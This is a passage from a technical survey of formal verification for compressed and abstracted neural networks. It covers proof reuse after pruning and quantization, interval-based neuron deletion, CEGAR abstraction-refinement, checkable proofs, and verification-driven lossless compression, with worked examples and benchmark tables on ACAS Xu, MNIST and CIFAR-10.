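All the speedups shrink as compression changes the network more. IVAN was 1.9 to 4.4 times as fast as its baseline on 16-bit versions of the image classifiers, but only 1.3 to 2.0 times on 8-bit versions. When Ugare and colleagues changed every weight at random by 10%, IVAN was slower than the baseline on four of five networks. FANC was about 2.8 times as fast as starting from scratch on a fully connected MNIST network with up to 60% of its weights pruned. At 70% the speedup dropped to 1.09, and at 80% FANC was slightly slower.

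Before trying FANC, a team can estimate the change with little compute by running sample images through both networks and recording the largest relative difference in any layer's output. In the MNIST example, this difference was 0.10 at 60% pruning and 0.16 at 70%. It can help predict the speedup but cannot be used to prove anything about g.

For MUC-G4, Li and Li counted how many of the original's cores still held on the compressed network. After quantization of the ACAS Xu networks, at least 95% of the cores still held in 94% of cases, and at least 90% in every case. After pruning of the MNIST networks, at least 80% still held in only 47% of cases, and fewer than 20% in 17%. In three pruned cases, the old cores misdirected the search and made MUC-G4 much slower than the plain solver. Quantization probably preserves cores better because it leaves every connection in place. But the two experiments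 also used different networks and properties, so the type of compression may not explain the whole difference.

Reuse can also speed up probabilistic guarantees. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2024) applies reuse to randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and derives a robustness guarantee from the votes. The paper reports speedups of up to 4.1 times on modified networks.

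### When templates are worth using

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, examined why templates help in some settings and slow verification in others. Their cost model considers r queries about one image and a network with L layers of equal cost ν. The verifier makes m templates at layer k, and a fraction ρ of the queries fall inside one. The speedup is

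S = 1 / (1 + λm/r + ηm/(Lν) − ρ(L − k)/L).

Making one template takes as much work as λ full verifications, and comparing a query with one template takes η work. The last term is the work saved by stopping at layer k.

This example assumes seven layers, two templates at layer 3, 729 queries, λ = 8, and comparisons that add 3% to the baseline time. Making the templates adds another 16/729, or about 2%. If 80% of the queries match, the saving is 0.8 × 4/7, or 46%, and S is about 1.7. The method breaks even at a match rate of about 9%. With a single query, making the templates would take as long as 16 full verifications.

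For a compressed network, the formula also needs a term for verifying the templates again on g, which in this example would add only about 0.2% of the baseline time. Compression therefore matters mostly through its effect on ρ, because only templates that remain valid on g can match a query.

Das and colleagues explain low match rates by which neurons are stable. A template has to contain the whole range of every query it covers, so a neuron that is unstable in any of those queries is unstable in the template too. Suppose each of 15 queries has ten unstable neurons in a layer of 200. The template needs only ten unstable neurons if they are the same ten in every query, but it needs 150 if no two queries share any, and the bounds will then probably be too loose to prove anything. This overlap is measured by the share of jointly stable neurons, which is the share of neurons in a layer that are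 stable in at least a chosen percentage p of the queries.

Across six training methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a higher share of jointly stable neurons usually went with more template matches. Both tended to be low in the first layer and higher in later ones, where a match saves less work. Networks trained for provable robustness generally had more matches than ordinary ones. Two CIFAR-10 networks were exceptions, with many jointly stable neurons in their early layers but few matches, so the share is more useful for ruling templates out than for guaranteeing that they will work.

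Das and colleagues then built FastCert, which tries 200 sample queries per image and uses the cost model to choose the layers and number of templates, or to use none. They tested it on 750,000 queries per network about robustness to changes in a few pixels. FastCert was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier strategy of always placing one template at fixed layers, and it did better in 46 of 48 configurations. Where templates didn't help, the fixed strategy slowed verification by about 10% on average, and FastCert slowed it by 1.6%. FastCert was at most 2.1 times as fast as verification without templates.

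This evidence about compressed networks is only indirect, because every template in the study came from the same network as the queries. The results are still a reason for caution about FANC's speedups, since Ugare and colleagues used only networks trained for robustness, and templates tend to match on such networks. A team could apply FastCert's sampling to g by verifying the old templates on g and measuring how many of 200 queries match. If the match rate is below the break-even point, the team would start from scratch.

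## Keeping the original: building a smaller network whose proofs carry over

Sometimes the product has to keep running the original network f, perhaps because every pruned version loses too much accuracy. A smaller network can still make the proof easier. The team builds an abstract network g from f for the query, proves the property on g and then discards g, so g's accuracy doesn't matter. But g has to be easier to verify than f, and its outputs have to contain those of f without being so wide that the property fails on g.

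### The implication that makes a proof carry over

The property holds on an abstract network g if, for every x in P, every value in the range g(x) satisfies Q. Whoever constructs g must guarantee that if the property holds on g, it also holds on f.

Containment, f(x) ∈ g(x) for all x in P, is enough. The proof takes two lines:

1. Take any x in P. By containment, f(x) is one of the values in g(x).
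2. The property holds on g, so every value in g(x) satisfies Q, including f(x).

If the property fails on g, the implication gives no information about f.

To prove an upper limit such as "the output never exceeds 2.5", g can output a single number, provided that g(x) ≥ f(x) for every x in P. Such a network can't prove a lower limit, because f may be far below g. To prove a lower limit, one can negate the output of f and bound the result from above.

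### Deleting neurons but keeping their range

Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, get containment by deleting neurons and recording the range of what those neurons could have contributed. For a hidden layer k, the construction has four steps:

1. For each neuron in the layer, compute an interval that contains its output for every x in P.
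2. Choose a set B of neurons to delete, preferably ones with narrow intervals.
3. Delete these neurons together with their incoming and outgoing weights.
4. Multiply the interval of each deleted neuron by its outgoing weights, and add the results to the biases of the next layer.

If W_B holds the outgoing weights of the deleted neurons and I_B their intervals, the next layer's bias changes from b to

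b + W_B I_B,

which is now an interval. For any x in P, the true output of a deleted neuron lies in its interval, so its true contribution lies in the added range. The neurons that remain still compute what they computed in f. The weighted sums of f in the next layer therefore lie within the ranges computed by g, and the same argument applies at every later layer.

In an example from Elboher, Isac and colleagues' 2025 paper on proof production, three neurons have the ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11] and outgoing weights of 1, 1 and −5. Deleting them therefore adds [−0.55, −0.45] to the output neuron's bias.

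Neuron pruning does step 3 but skips step 4, which amounts to assuming that the deleted neurons always output zero. Here that would shift the output by about 0.5. A more careful pruning method could add the average, −0.5, to the bias, but the pruned network would still leave out the remaining error of up to 0.05, and a proof about that network might hold only because that error was left out.

### The three-neuron example with an interval

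Pruning h₃ from the three-neuron network f = h₁ − 0.5h₂ + 5h₃ led to a proof that did not hold for f. With both inputs in [0, 1], h₃ lies in [0, 0.2]. Its outgoing weight is 5, so deleting it soundly adds [0, 1] to the output:

g(x) = h₁ − 0.5h₂ + [0, 1].

The first two terms never exceed 2, so g never exceeds 3. This proves "at most 3.2" for g and therefore for f. The property "at most 2.5" fails on g. At (1, 1), for instance, g gives the interval [2, 3]. Running f on that input gives 3, so f also violates the property.

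A verifier might also have returned (0.8, 0.8), where g gives [1.6, 2.6] but f is only 1.6. That counterexample is spurious, even though f violates the property elsewhere.

If x₁ is restricted to at most 0.9, the interval [0, 1] is still sound, because bounds that hold on all of P also hold on any subset of P. But it is looser than necessary. At (0.9, 1), the first two terms of g sum to 1.9, and adding the interval gives an upper bound of 2.9. This exceeds the limit of 2.5, but f is 2.4 there, so the counterexample is spurious. On the restricted set, h₃ never exceeds 0.1, so its recomputed contribution is [0, 0.5]. With this interval, g never exceeds 2.4, which proves the property for f.

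In this case the bound is exact, because h₁ and h₃ are largest at the same input. In general, an interval bias loses the relation between a deleted neuron and the neurons that remain, as well as relations within the next layer. Suppose a deleted neuron r with range [0, 1] feeds two active neurons a and b with weight 1 each, and the output is a − b. The contributions of r cancel in f, but the biases of a and b vary independently in g, which adds [−1, 1] to the output.

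*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) avoids the second loss by keeping r as an extra input. The method cuts r's incoming connections, lets its value vary freely within its computed bounds, and removes every earlier neuron that no longer affects the output. Both a and b then receive the same value of r. The tool, CNN-Abs, suits convolutional networks because each neuron has few connections, so cutting some of them disconnects many earlier neurons. In a fully connected layer, most earlier neurons would still affect the output through the remaining connections.

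### Choosing which neurons to delete

Deleting many neurons with narrow intervals can still produce a wide interval in the next layer. If a layer loses 100 neurons whose intervals are each 0.02 wide, and each connects to the same neuron in the next layer with a weight of size 0.1, that neuron's bias becomes an interval 100 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.2 wide.

Ladner and Althoff control this with a tolerance δ. A group of neurons can be deleted if all their intervals lie within δ of some common value. They call this merging because one constant neuron could replace the group, but they then add the constant to the next layer's bias and remove the group entirely. For fully connected networks, they mostly use values at which the activation function levels off (0 for ReLU, 0 and 1 for the sigmoid). For convolutional networks, they take the values from the centres of the neurons' intervals. Neighbouring pixels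 in a patch of sky have similar colours, so the neurons that process them have similar outputs, which need not be near 0 or 1.

The bounds take time to compute because the verifier, CORA, uses zonotopes, which require a lot of computation in large layers. CORA therefore reduces the network layer by layer during the proof. It first computes simple interval bounds one layer ahead, then deletes neurons and passes the zonotope only through the remaining ones.

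The user doesn't have to set δ. The tool starts with a very small target for the share of neurons to keep and finds a matching δ by binary search. If the proof fails, it raises the target and tries again, up to 100%, which is the original network.

### Reductions and running times

The effect of δ depends on the activation function. Ladner and Althoff tested two MNIST classifiers with six hidden layers of 200 neurons each, at ε = 0.005. In the table, "verified" means the share of images verified on the original network that CORA also verified on the reduced one.

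| Tolerance δ | Sigmoid: neurons kept | Sigmoid: verified | ReLU: neurons kept | ReLU: verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23.9% | 69% | 55.0% | 76% |
| 0.01 | 37.0% | 99% | 55.0% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 42.4% | 100% | 55.7% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 63.8% | 100% | 56.2% | 100% |

The size of the reduced ReLU network hardly changes, because most of the deleted neurons are off throughout P. Removing those needs no interval.

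The size of P has a larger effect on the ReLU network. With δ = 0.01, the tool kept 28% of the neurons at ε = 0.001, 36% at ε = 0.002 and 55% at ε = 0.005. Larger perturbations widen the intervals and leave fewer neurons permanently off, so the method removes the fewest neurons for the queries that are already hardest.

At ε = 0.01, three other fully connected MNIST networks, with 512 to 1,536 hidden neurons, kept 5% to 15% of their neurons, and CORA still verified every image. Three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks shrank to about 10% of their original size on average. *Specification-Driven Neural Network Reduction for Scalable Formal Verification*, an earlier preprint by Ladner and Althoff, claims reductions to less than 5%, which is better read as a best case.

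Verification time fell roughly in line with the number of neurons. For a convolutional MNIST network, Ladner and Althoff also compressed the input image, grouping pixels of similar brightness and keeping error bounds for each group. On average, 28 of the 784 inputs remained, and the time fell from 4.59 seconds to 0.78. The gain on ACAS Xu was smaller. In one example, the tool kept 61% of the neurons and the time fell from 7.38 seconds to 4.21, including the reduction itself. These times compare CORA with and without the reduction, so they don't show whether it would help a faster verifier such as α,β-CROWN.

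A reduced network of this kind is valid only for the input set P used to build it, so verifying robustness for another image requires another network. It can be reused on subsets of P. In the ACAS Xu example, CORA split the input set into pieces and used one reduced network for all of them. Ladner and Althoff also tested reuse on a neural controller that holds a quadrotor at a fixed altitude. They took the set of states the quadrotor could be in after four seconds, enlarged it by a factor of 1.5, and built a reduced controller for that set. The reduced controller was valid for 60% of the remaining controller evaluations, and CORA used the original for the rest.

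Two related approaches have had less success at combining small networks with useful guarantees. *DeepAbstract* clusters neurons by their outputs on a dataset, but according to Ladner and Althoff, 80% to 90% of the neurons remain when it must provide formal error bounds. Other researchers replace the weights with intervals, which shrank ACAS Xu networks to 10 neurons but gave output ranges with a radius of up to 10¹⁷.

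### Merging neurons by the direction of their effect

In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz build an abstract network whose single output is never below that of f, so any upper bound proved for the abstract network also holds for f. Many other properties can be reduced to this form by adding a few neurons to the network.

The construction relies on knowing which way each neuron pushes the output. A neuron is increasing if raising its value never lowers the output, and decreasing if raising its value never raises the output. In a deep network, one neuron may push the output up through some connections and down through others, so the first step splits such neurons into copies, working backwards from the output. Each copy has the same incoming weights and bias as the original neuron, but keeps only the outgoing weights that push the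 output in one direction.

For example, suppose a neuron has an outgoing weight of 2 to an increasing neuron, 4 to a decreasing neuron and −1 to another increasing neuron. One copy keeps the weight 2 and is increasing, while the other keeps 4 and −1 and is decreasing. The network still computes the same function.

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz also separate positive from negative outgoing weights, so their version can need four copies of each neuron. *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) shows that two copies are enough.

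The second step merges pairs of neurons of the same kind within a layer. For two increasing neurons:

- each incoming weight of the merged neuron is the larger of the two original weights, and the same goes for the bias;
- each outgoing weight is the sum of the two original weights.

For decreasing neurons, the smaller incoming weight and bias replace the larger. The previous layer's ReLU outputs are never negative, so larger weights can only increase the weighted sum. A merged increasing neuron is therefore at least as large as either neuron it replaces, and the output can only rise or stay the same. (If the network's inputs can be negative, one has to shift them first, so that this also holds in the first hidden layer.)

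In the three-neuron network, h₁ and h₃ are increasing and h₂ is decreasing. Both h₁ and h₃ have incoming weights of 1 and 1. Their biases are 0 and −1.8, and the larger is 0. Their outgoing weights of 1 and 5 add up to 6. Merging them gives

g(x) = 6 max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 0.5h₂.

At (1, 1), g is 12 and f is 3. At (0.5, 0.5), g is 6 and f is 1. The merged network is sound, but the lowest upper limit it can prove is 12, compared with 3 for the interval method. The weight of 5, which applied only in a small corner of the input square before merging, now applies almost everywhere.

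Liu and colleagues add a second operation, called freezing, for such cases. It replaces an increasing neuron with its upper bound over P, or a decreasing neuron with its lower bound, and moves the constant into the next bias. Freezing h₃ at 0.2 gives h₁ − 0.5h₂ + 1, which never exceeds 3. This is the upper end of the interval network. Freezing h₂ at 0 removes it, which is why pruning the neuron with the smallest outgoing weight happened to be safe for upper limits in this example.

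In one example from Liu and colleagues, a network outputs 5 on some input. Merging two of its neurons raises the output to 15, while freezing one of them instead raises it only to 7. Their tool, NARv, estimates how much accuracy each operation would lose and chooses the better one at every step.

Unlike freezing and interval biases, merging gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on bounds computed for a particular P, so you can use one merged network for many queries about the same output. The version with four kinds of neurons can also shrink each hidden layer to at most four neurons, however large f was, if merging continues until no eligible pairs are left.

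### The refinement loop

A very small abstract network often produces spurious counterexamples. The standard response is a loop known as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR:

1. Build an abstract network g.
2. Run the verifier on g. If the property holds there, it holds on f, and the loop ends.
3. Otherwise, run f on the counterexample. If f violates the property too, the fault is real, and the loop ends.
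4. If the counterexample is spurious, refine g by undoing some merges or restoring some deleted neurons, and return to step 2.

The loop always ends if the verifier finishes every query. There are only finitely many merges and deletions to undo, and once they are all undone, g computes the same function as f and can't produce a spurious counterexample. An incomplete verifier may neither prove the property nor return a counterexample. If this still happens when g is back to full size, the loop ends without an answer.

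Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz use the spurious counterexample to help decide which neuron to split off from a merged one. They look for a neuron whose value on that input differs greatly from the merged neuron's, and whose incoming weights also changed a lot. In their example, three neurons with incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3) are merged into one with weights (4, −1). On the input (1, 0), the three neurons output 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron outputs 4. For each neuron, they multiply the largest change in a weight by the change in value. The scores are 3 × 3 = 9, 0 and 2 × 2 = 4, so they split off the first neuron.

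The order of undoing merges can matter. Suppose neurons a and b feed neurons c and d, all of them increasing, with weights of 1 from a to c, 3 from a to d, 3 from b to c and 1 from b to d. Merging c and d first gives incoming weights of 3 from a and 3 from b, and then merging a and b gives a single weight of 6. Merging a and b first gives weights of 4 to both c and d, and then merging c and d gives a single weight of 4. Liu and colleagues point out that undoing steps in an arbitrary order may produce a network that no longer bounds f. NARv records the dependencies between steps and undoes a step only when no remaining step depends on it.

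Interval deletion has a milder version of this problem. Rerunning it to keep more neurons always gives a sound network, but the new run may delete different neurons, so its output ranges might not lie inside the old ones. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) keeps the new ranges inside the old ones by deleting only neurons that the previous run also deleted.

### What refinement costs

Every unsuccessful round adds to the total time. If each round takes twice as long as the one before, the unsuccessful rounds together take less time than the final one. If refinement restores one neuron at a time, each round may take nearly as long as the next, and a hundred rounds can take far longer than verifying f once. In the construction with four kinds of neurons, the fully refined network can have four times as many hidden neurons as f. At that point it makes more sense to run the verifier on f itself.

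Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz tested the loop on ACAS Xu, with Marabou as the verifier and a limit of 20 hours per query. They checked two properties on each of the 45 networks, then ran 20 robustness queries per network. The original networks have 310 neurons, counting inputs and outputs. The median times cover queries that both versions solved and count only the time spent inside Marabou.

| | Two properties, 90 queries | Robustness, 900 queries |
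|---|---|---|
| Solved with abstraction | 58 | 805 |
| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
| Median time with abstraction | 1,045 s | 0.026 s |
| Median time, Marabou alone | 63,671 s | 15.07 s |
| Average size of the final abstract network | 385 neurons | 104 neurons |

Abstraction made typical queries much faster in both experiments, but it solved 88 fewer robustness queries than Marabou alone, presumably because refinement used up the available time. In the first experiment, the final abstract networks were larger on average than the originals, because the method starts by splitting neurons into copies. They were still easier to verify, so the number of neurons was again a poor guide to difficulty.

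Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz also compared two ways to start the loop: merging as much as possible, or merging only until the property fails on any of a set of sample inputs. They expected stopping early to save time, but merging as much as possible was almost always faster, perhaps because Marabou handled the tiny networks so quickly.

These comparisons use the Marabou of 2020, so they say little about whether the loop is worth using with current verifiers.

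Later versions made the loop faster. Liu and colleagues report that NARv was 11.6 to 26.6 times as fast as the 2020 tool, and that it cut Marabou's verification time by up to 86.3%. In *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022) found that earlier methods often produced networks too abstract to be useful. Their tool, CEGARETTE, abstracts and refines the property together with the network, so the network can be small and still accurate enough.

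Ostrovsky and colleagues ran 900 robustness queries on three convolutional MNIST networks with 2,719 to 4,636 neurons and looked at where the refinement loop ended. CNN-Abs solved 13% more queries than Marabou alone and was 15.7% faster on average on the queries that both solved. Almost all of the benefit came from queries where the property held. CNN-Abs proved 61 of these that Marabou alone could not finish, usually on a small network after few refinements. When the property was false, the loop often continued until it had restored the original network. Ostrovsky and colleagues conclude that gradual refinement is ineffective.

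A team that suspects a fault should therefore try attacking f before building any abstraction. If the property probably holds, it is sensible to try one or two small abstract networks first and, if that doesn't produce a proof, verify f directly.

Some recent verifiers use spurious counterexamples without building a smaller network. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses them to decide which neuron a branch-and-bound verifier should split next. The verifier's linear bounds already give the input at which the property comes closest to failing, so finding a spurious counterexample takes little extra work.

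### Proofs of the abstraction step that a separate program can check

The guarantee about f depends on both the verifier and the tool that built g. A bug in either could produce a false proof. Marabou's checkable proofs cover only g, the network it analysed. If the abstraction tool computed an interval wrongly, Marabou's proof about g could be correct without guaranteeing anything about f.

Elboher and colleagues propose a checkable proof for the missing half, based on CORA's interval deletion. The checker receives f, P and g. It starts from a trivial abstract network g₀, which is f with an interval of width zero added to every bias. It then reconstructs the deletions one layer at a time and establishes the chain

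f(x) ∈ g₀(x) ⊆ g₁(x) ⊆ … ⊆ g(x) for all x in P.

At each layer, the checker confirms that the remaining weights and ordinary biases are exact copies of those in f, and that each added interval equals the deleted neurons' bounds multiplied by their outgoing weights. This needs no search, so the work grows with the number of weights, not the number of case splits. The computation is also small enough to use exact arithmetic, which removes the risk of rounding errors.

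Marabou doesn't accept interval biases directly, so the paper suggests two translations. One replaces the equation for each neuron's weighted sum with two inequalities, using the lower and upper ends of the bias interval. The other adds an input variable that can take any value in the interval and connects it to the neuron. To save time, the loop first verifies g without recording a proof, and produces the two proofs only once it has established that the property holds.

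Their worked example contains a mistake that such a checker would catch. The three deleted neurons contribute between −0.55 and −0.45 to the output, but in the example of the translation for Marabou, the output neuron's bias ranges from −0.05 to 0.45. The two intervals don't overlap, so the translated network would not contain f, and a proof that the translated network's output is never negative would not carry over to f.

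The 2025 paper had no implementation or measurements, but described plans to measure proof size, verification time and checking time. The version in the conference proceedings, *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* (2026), still describes the work as preliminary, and no evaluation seems to have appeared by December 2026.

There has been more progress on the verifier's half. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, present a checker that has been proved sound with the theorem prover Imandra. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) defines certificates in exact fractions for bound propagation and for showing that a case is impossible, but doesn't cover merged or deleted neurons. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2026), in *Proof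 Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, note that verifiers' proofs tend to be extremely large, which limits their use. Abstraction might help, since a smaller network should usually need a shorter proof, but nobody has measured this yet.

### Why fine-tuning breaks the guarantee

Fine-tuning an abstract network to follow f more closely, as engineers might do with a pruned one, breaks both constructions.

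With interval deletion, the added interval covers only what the deleted neurons contributed. Containment also requires the remaining neurons to compute exactly what they compute in f. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the weight of h₁ in the three-neuron example from 1 to 0.8, which gives

0.8h₁ − 0.5h₂ + [0, 1].

This network's output never exceeds 2.6, so a verifier would prove that it is at most 2.7. But f(1, 1) is 3, so the property is false for f. In the proposed proof format, the checker would reject this network because 0.8 is not a copy of the weight in f.

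With directional merging, the guarantee depends on each merged weight being large enough or small enough. In the merged network g = 6 max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 0.5h₂, the weight of 6 fits f very badly on average, because f equals h₁ − 0.5h₂ on 98% of inputs. Training would therefore lower the 6 towards 1. At 1.2, g(1, 1) is 2.4, which is below f(1, 1), so the bound fails. Some changes, such as raising the 6 to 7, preserve the guarantee but only make the bound looser.

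One can repair the fine-tuned interval network by also bounding the effect of the weight change. The weight of h₁ fell by 0.2, and h₁ lies in [0, 2], so the change removed between 0 and 0.4 from the output. Widening the interval from [0, 1] to [0, 1.4] restores containment, and the proved limit becomes 3 again. This is easy for one weight in the last layer, but fine-tuning a deep network changes nearly every weight, and each change alters the inputs of all later layers. The repair then requires bounding the difference between two whole networks. If f itself needs fine-tuning, it is simplest to fine-tune it first and build the abstract network from the result.

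## Removing only what a verifier shows to be removable

If a neuron outputs zero for every input in the set, deleting it changes nothing, and no interval has to make up for the loss. A verifier can prove that a neuron is of this kind. The smaller network g is then an ordinary network that can run in the product, and it can also stand in for the original f in a proof. Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, call two networks locally equivalent on a set D if

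f(x) = g(x) for all x in D.

A proof or counterexample for either network about inputs in D then applies to the other. The removal loses no accuracy, so g needs no fine-tuning.

### Deleting, folding and approximating a neuron

In the earlier three-neuron network f = h₁ − 0.5h₂ + 5h₃, both inputs lie in [0, 1] and h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.8). Deleting h₃ requires a proof that no input makes x₁ + x₂ − 1.8 positive. The input (1, 1) makes it 0.2, so no such proof exists for the full input set. But if x₁ never exceeds 0.8, the sum is at most 0.8 + 1 − 1.8 = 0, and the pruned network h₁ − 0.5h₂ equals f exactly on this smaller set.

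The neuron h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) is always active on the whole square, so its ReLU does nothing. Folding it into the output gives

f = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5h₂ + 5h₃,

which has two ReLU neurons instead of three.

In a deep network, folding one neuron creates connections that skip a layer, and some tools don't accept those. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) merges active neurons instead. Suppose a = x₁ + 1 and b = x₂ + 1 are always active and the next layer uses only 3a − 2b, which equals 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1. This can be as low as −1, so the merged neuron computes 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 2, which is never negative, and the next layer subtracts 1. In general, each neuron in the next layer needs one merged neuron, so merging shrinks the network only if the active neurons outnumber the neurons in the next layer.

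An unstable neuron can still go if a small change in the output is acceptable. Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, replace its ReLU with a straight line and then fold it. If the weighted sum z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the line with the smallest worst-case error is

uz/(u − l) + e, where e = −lu/(2(u − l)),

and e is also that error. For h₃, l = −1.8 and u = 0.2, so the line is 0.1z + 0.09 and the error is at most 0.09. The outgoing weight of 5 turns this into at most 0.45 at the output. With h₁ folded as well, the reduced network is

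g = 1.5(x₁ + x₂) − 0.45 − 0.5h₂.

It has one ReLU neuron and never exceeds 2.55, which proves that f never exceeds 2.55 + 0.45 = 3.

On uniformly drawn inputs, this g differs from f by about 0.17 on average, compared with 0.0067 for the network pruned by deleting h₃. But its worst-case difference is 0.45, compared with 1.0 for the pruned network. Anyone choosing between the two by test error would pick the pruned network, even though its worst-case difference is larger.

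### How tolerances accumulate

Suppose replacing each of two neurons in a layer introduces an error of at most 0.01. A neuron in the next layer multiplies their outputs by weights 3 and −2, so its weighted sum can be wrong by up to 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.05. A ReLU never enlarges an error, and neither does the line that replaces it, because its slope is at most 1. If this neuron is also replaced with a tolerance of 0.01, its output can be wrong by up to 0.06. With an outgoing weight of 10, the network's output can then be wrong by up to 0.6.

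Lahav and Katz prove that a removal only adds its own error to the error already arriving at the neuron. However, the weights between layers multiply errors. If the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights add up to 10, an error present throughout one layer can grow 100,000-fold over the next five layers.

Tracking errors in each direction separately gives tighter bounds. If the two neurons above are replaced with zero, their outputs can only be too low, so the weighted sum is at most 0.03 too low or 0.02 too high, instead of 0.05 either way.

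### Dead neurons in ACAS Xu

Gokulanathan, Feldsher and colleagues (2020), in *Simplifying Neural Networks Using Formal Verification*, removed always-inactive neurons from the 45 ACAS Xu networks. An earlier version of the paper, *Simplifying Neural Networks with the Marabou Verification Engine* (2019), gives the details of the workflow:

1. Run the network on 20,000 random inputs and rule out every hidden neuron that is ever nonzero.
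2. For each remaining candidate, use Marabou to check whether any input makes it nonzero. The query includes only the layers up to that neuron.
3. Delete the neurons for which Marabou proves that no such input exists, along with any neurons that no longer feed anything.

Testing with random inputs narrowed the 13,500 hidden neurons to 1,069 candidates for removal. Marabou proved that 535 of these were removable and 15 were not, and it timed out after four hours on each of the other 519. On average, 4% of neurons could be removed. Most networks lost 11 to 15 of their 300 neurons, and one lost 29, which is where the paper's "as much as 10%" comes from.

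The queries that timed out alone used 2,076 hours of computing, although queries can run in parallel. A faster verifier would settle more of them, but even if all 519 neurons they tested were removable, the total removed would reach only 7.8%. A search for pairs of neurons with identical outputs found none to merge.

Gokulanathan and colleagues proved slightly less than the complete equivalence they claim between the reduced networks and the originals. Marabou can't express "nonzero", so they checked whether any input could make a neuron output at least 0.01. A proof that none can still allows the neuron to output anything below 0.01. They tried other thresholds on one network and found almost no difference, so the removed neurons are probably always zero. Proving exact equality would still require a query about the sign of the weighted sum before the ReLU.

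### More kinds of removable neuron

Lahav and Katz extended this work to always-active neurons and to replacements within a tolerance. Averaged over the same 45 networks, the gains were small:

| Neurons removed | Share of all neurons | Proved bound on the output error |
|---|---|---|
| Always inactive | 4.0% | 0 |
| Also always active | 4.2% | 0 |
| Also replaceable within 0.0001 | 4.2% | 0.02 |
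| Also replaceable within 0.001 | 4.6% | 2.64 |
| Also replaceable within 0.01 | 4.9% | 525.1 |

The loosest tolerance removes only about two more neurons per network than exact removal, but it makes the bound on the output error useless. Lahav and Katz say their bounds are far from tight, so the real error may be much smaller.

They also look for unstable neurons whose effect disappears later in the network. In the earlier example, the deleted neuron fed both a and b, the output was a − b, and interval deletion widened the output range. If a and b stay active with or without that neuron, a verifier that compares the original and pruned networks can prove that deleting it never changes the output.

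For classifiers, Lahav and Katz also accept a removal if the network chooses the same class as before on every input, a condition called Top-1 equivalence. In their example, a removal changes the scores on one input from 1.3 and 0.3 to 1.0 and 0.6, so the first class still has the higher score. After such a removal, proofs about the chosen class carry over to f, but proofs about the scores do not.

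### Slicing the input set

Few neurons are stable over all possible encounters between two aircraft, but many more are stable over a small range of encounters. Lahav and Katz therefore divided each of the five ACAS Xu input ranges into eight parts, which gives 8⁵ = 32,768 boxes. Each box gets a copy of the network reduced for that box alone. To evaluate an input, the system finds the box that contains it and runs that box's network.

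The reduction starts with mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which optimizes a linear quantity when some variables must be whole numbers. MILP bounds each neuron's weighted sum, with a limit of 10 seconds per query. This step alone proved an average of 67.3% of neurons stable across all the boxes. Lahav and Katz ran the remaining steps on 50 randomly chosen boxes. They ruled out candidates with 100,000 random inputs per box, then ran Marabou with a four-hour limit per query. The full process removed 82.5% of neurons on average, and another 7.2% remained undecided at the time limit. Most of the removed neurons were stable, but 12.3% of all neurons were removable only because removing them left the chosen class unchanged.

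The boxes varied widely. In some, every hidden neuron could go, which left a linear function. In another, only 58% could.

Slicing reduces the work per evaluation but takes more memory. If the 50 boxes are typical, the whole family contains about 1.7 million hidden neurons, compared with 300 in the original network. This is a drawback for ACAS Xu, whose networks were meant to save memory. Proving a property of f would also require verifying every small network whose box overlaps the input set.

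The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Splitting each pixel's range in half would already give an MNIST classifier 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶. In *Network Simplification*, the slides for their conference talk, Lahav and Katz say they don't expect the method to work well on image recognition. They suggest slicing at a narrow layer inside the network instead, but leave this for future work.

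### Lossless compression by optimization

Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam's tool, LEO, also uses MILP, but on image classifiers. It maximizes and minimizes each neuron's weighted sum over all 784-pixel images with pixel values between 0 and 1. That set contains every image an MNIST classifier can receive, so the equality holds for all valid inputs. The solver can stop early once it finds an input that shows a neuron is not stable or a bound that proves it is.

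How much could be removed depended on how the network was trained. For networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, ordinary training left nothing to remove. An ℓ₁ penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the training loss, made many neurons stable by shrinking their weights relative to their biases. A light penalty raised accuracy from 98.00% to 98.14% and allowed 14.9% compression. A penalty five times as strong allowed 30.8%, but accuracy fell to 97.14%. The analysis took six to eight minutes per network.

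All of this compression came from inactive neurons. LEO merges active neurons only if the weights of one are a linear combination of the weights of others, and this apparently never happened. With the light penalty, the second hidden layer had 18 active neurons on average. Zhong and colleagues' method could merge them into ten, one for each output.

In *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) replaced the separate problems for each neuron with a single one. The solver looks for an input that puts as many neurons as possible into a state (on or off) that no earlier input has produced. Each such input rules out stability for some neurons. When the solver proves that no further such input exists, the remaining neurons are all stable. This method was typically 83 times as fast as the earlier one on MNIST and 183 times on CIFAR-10.

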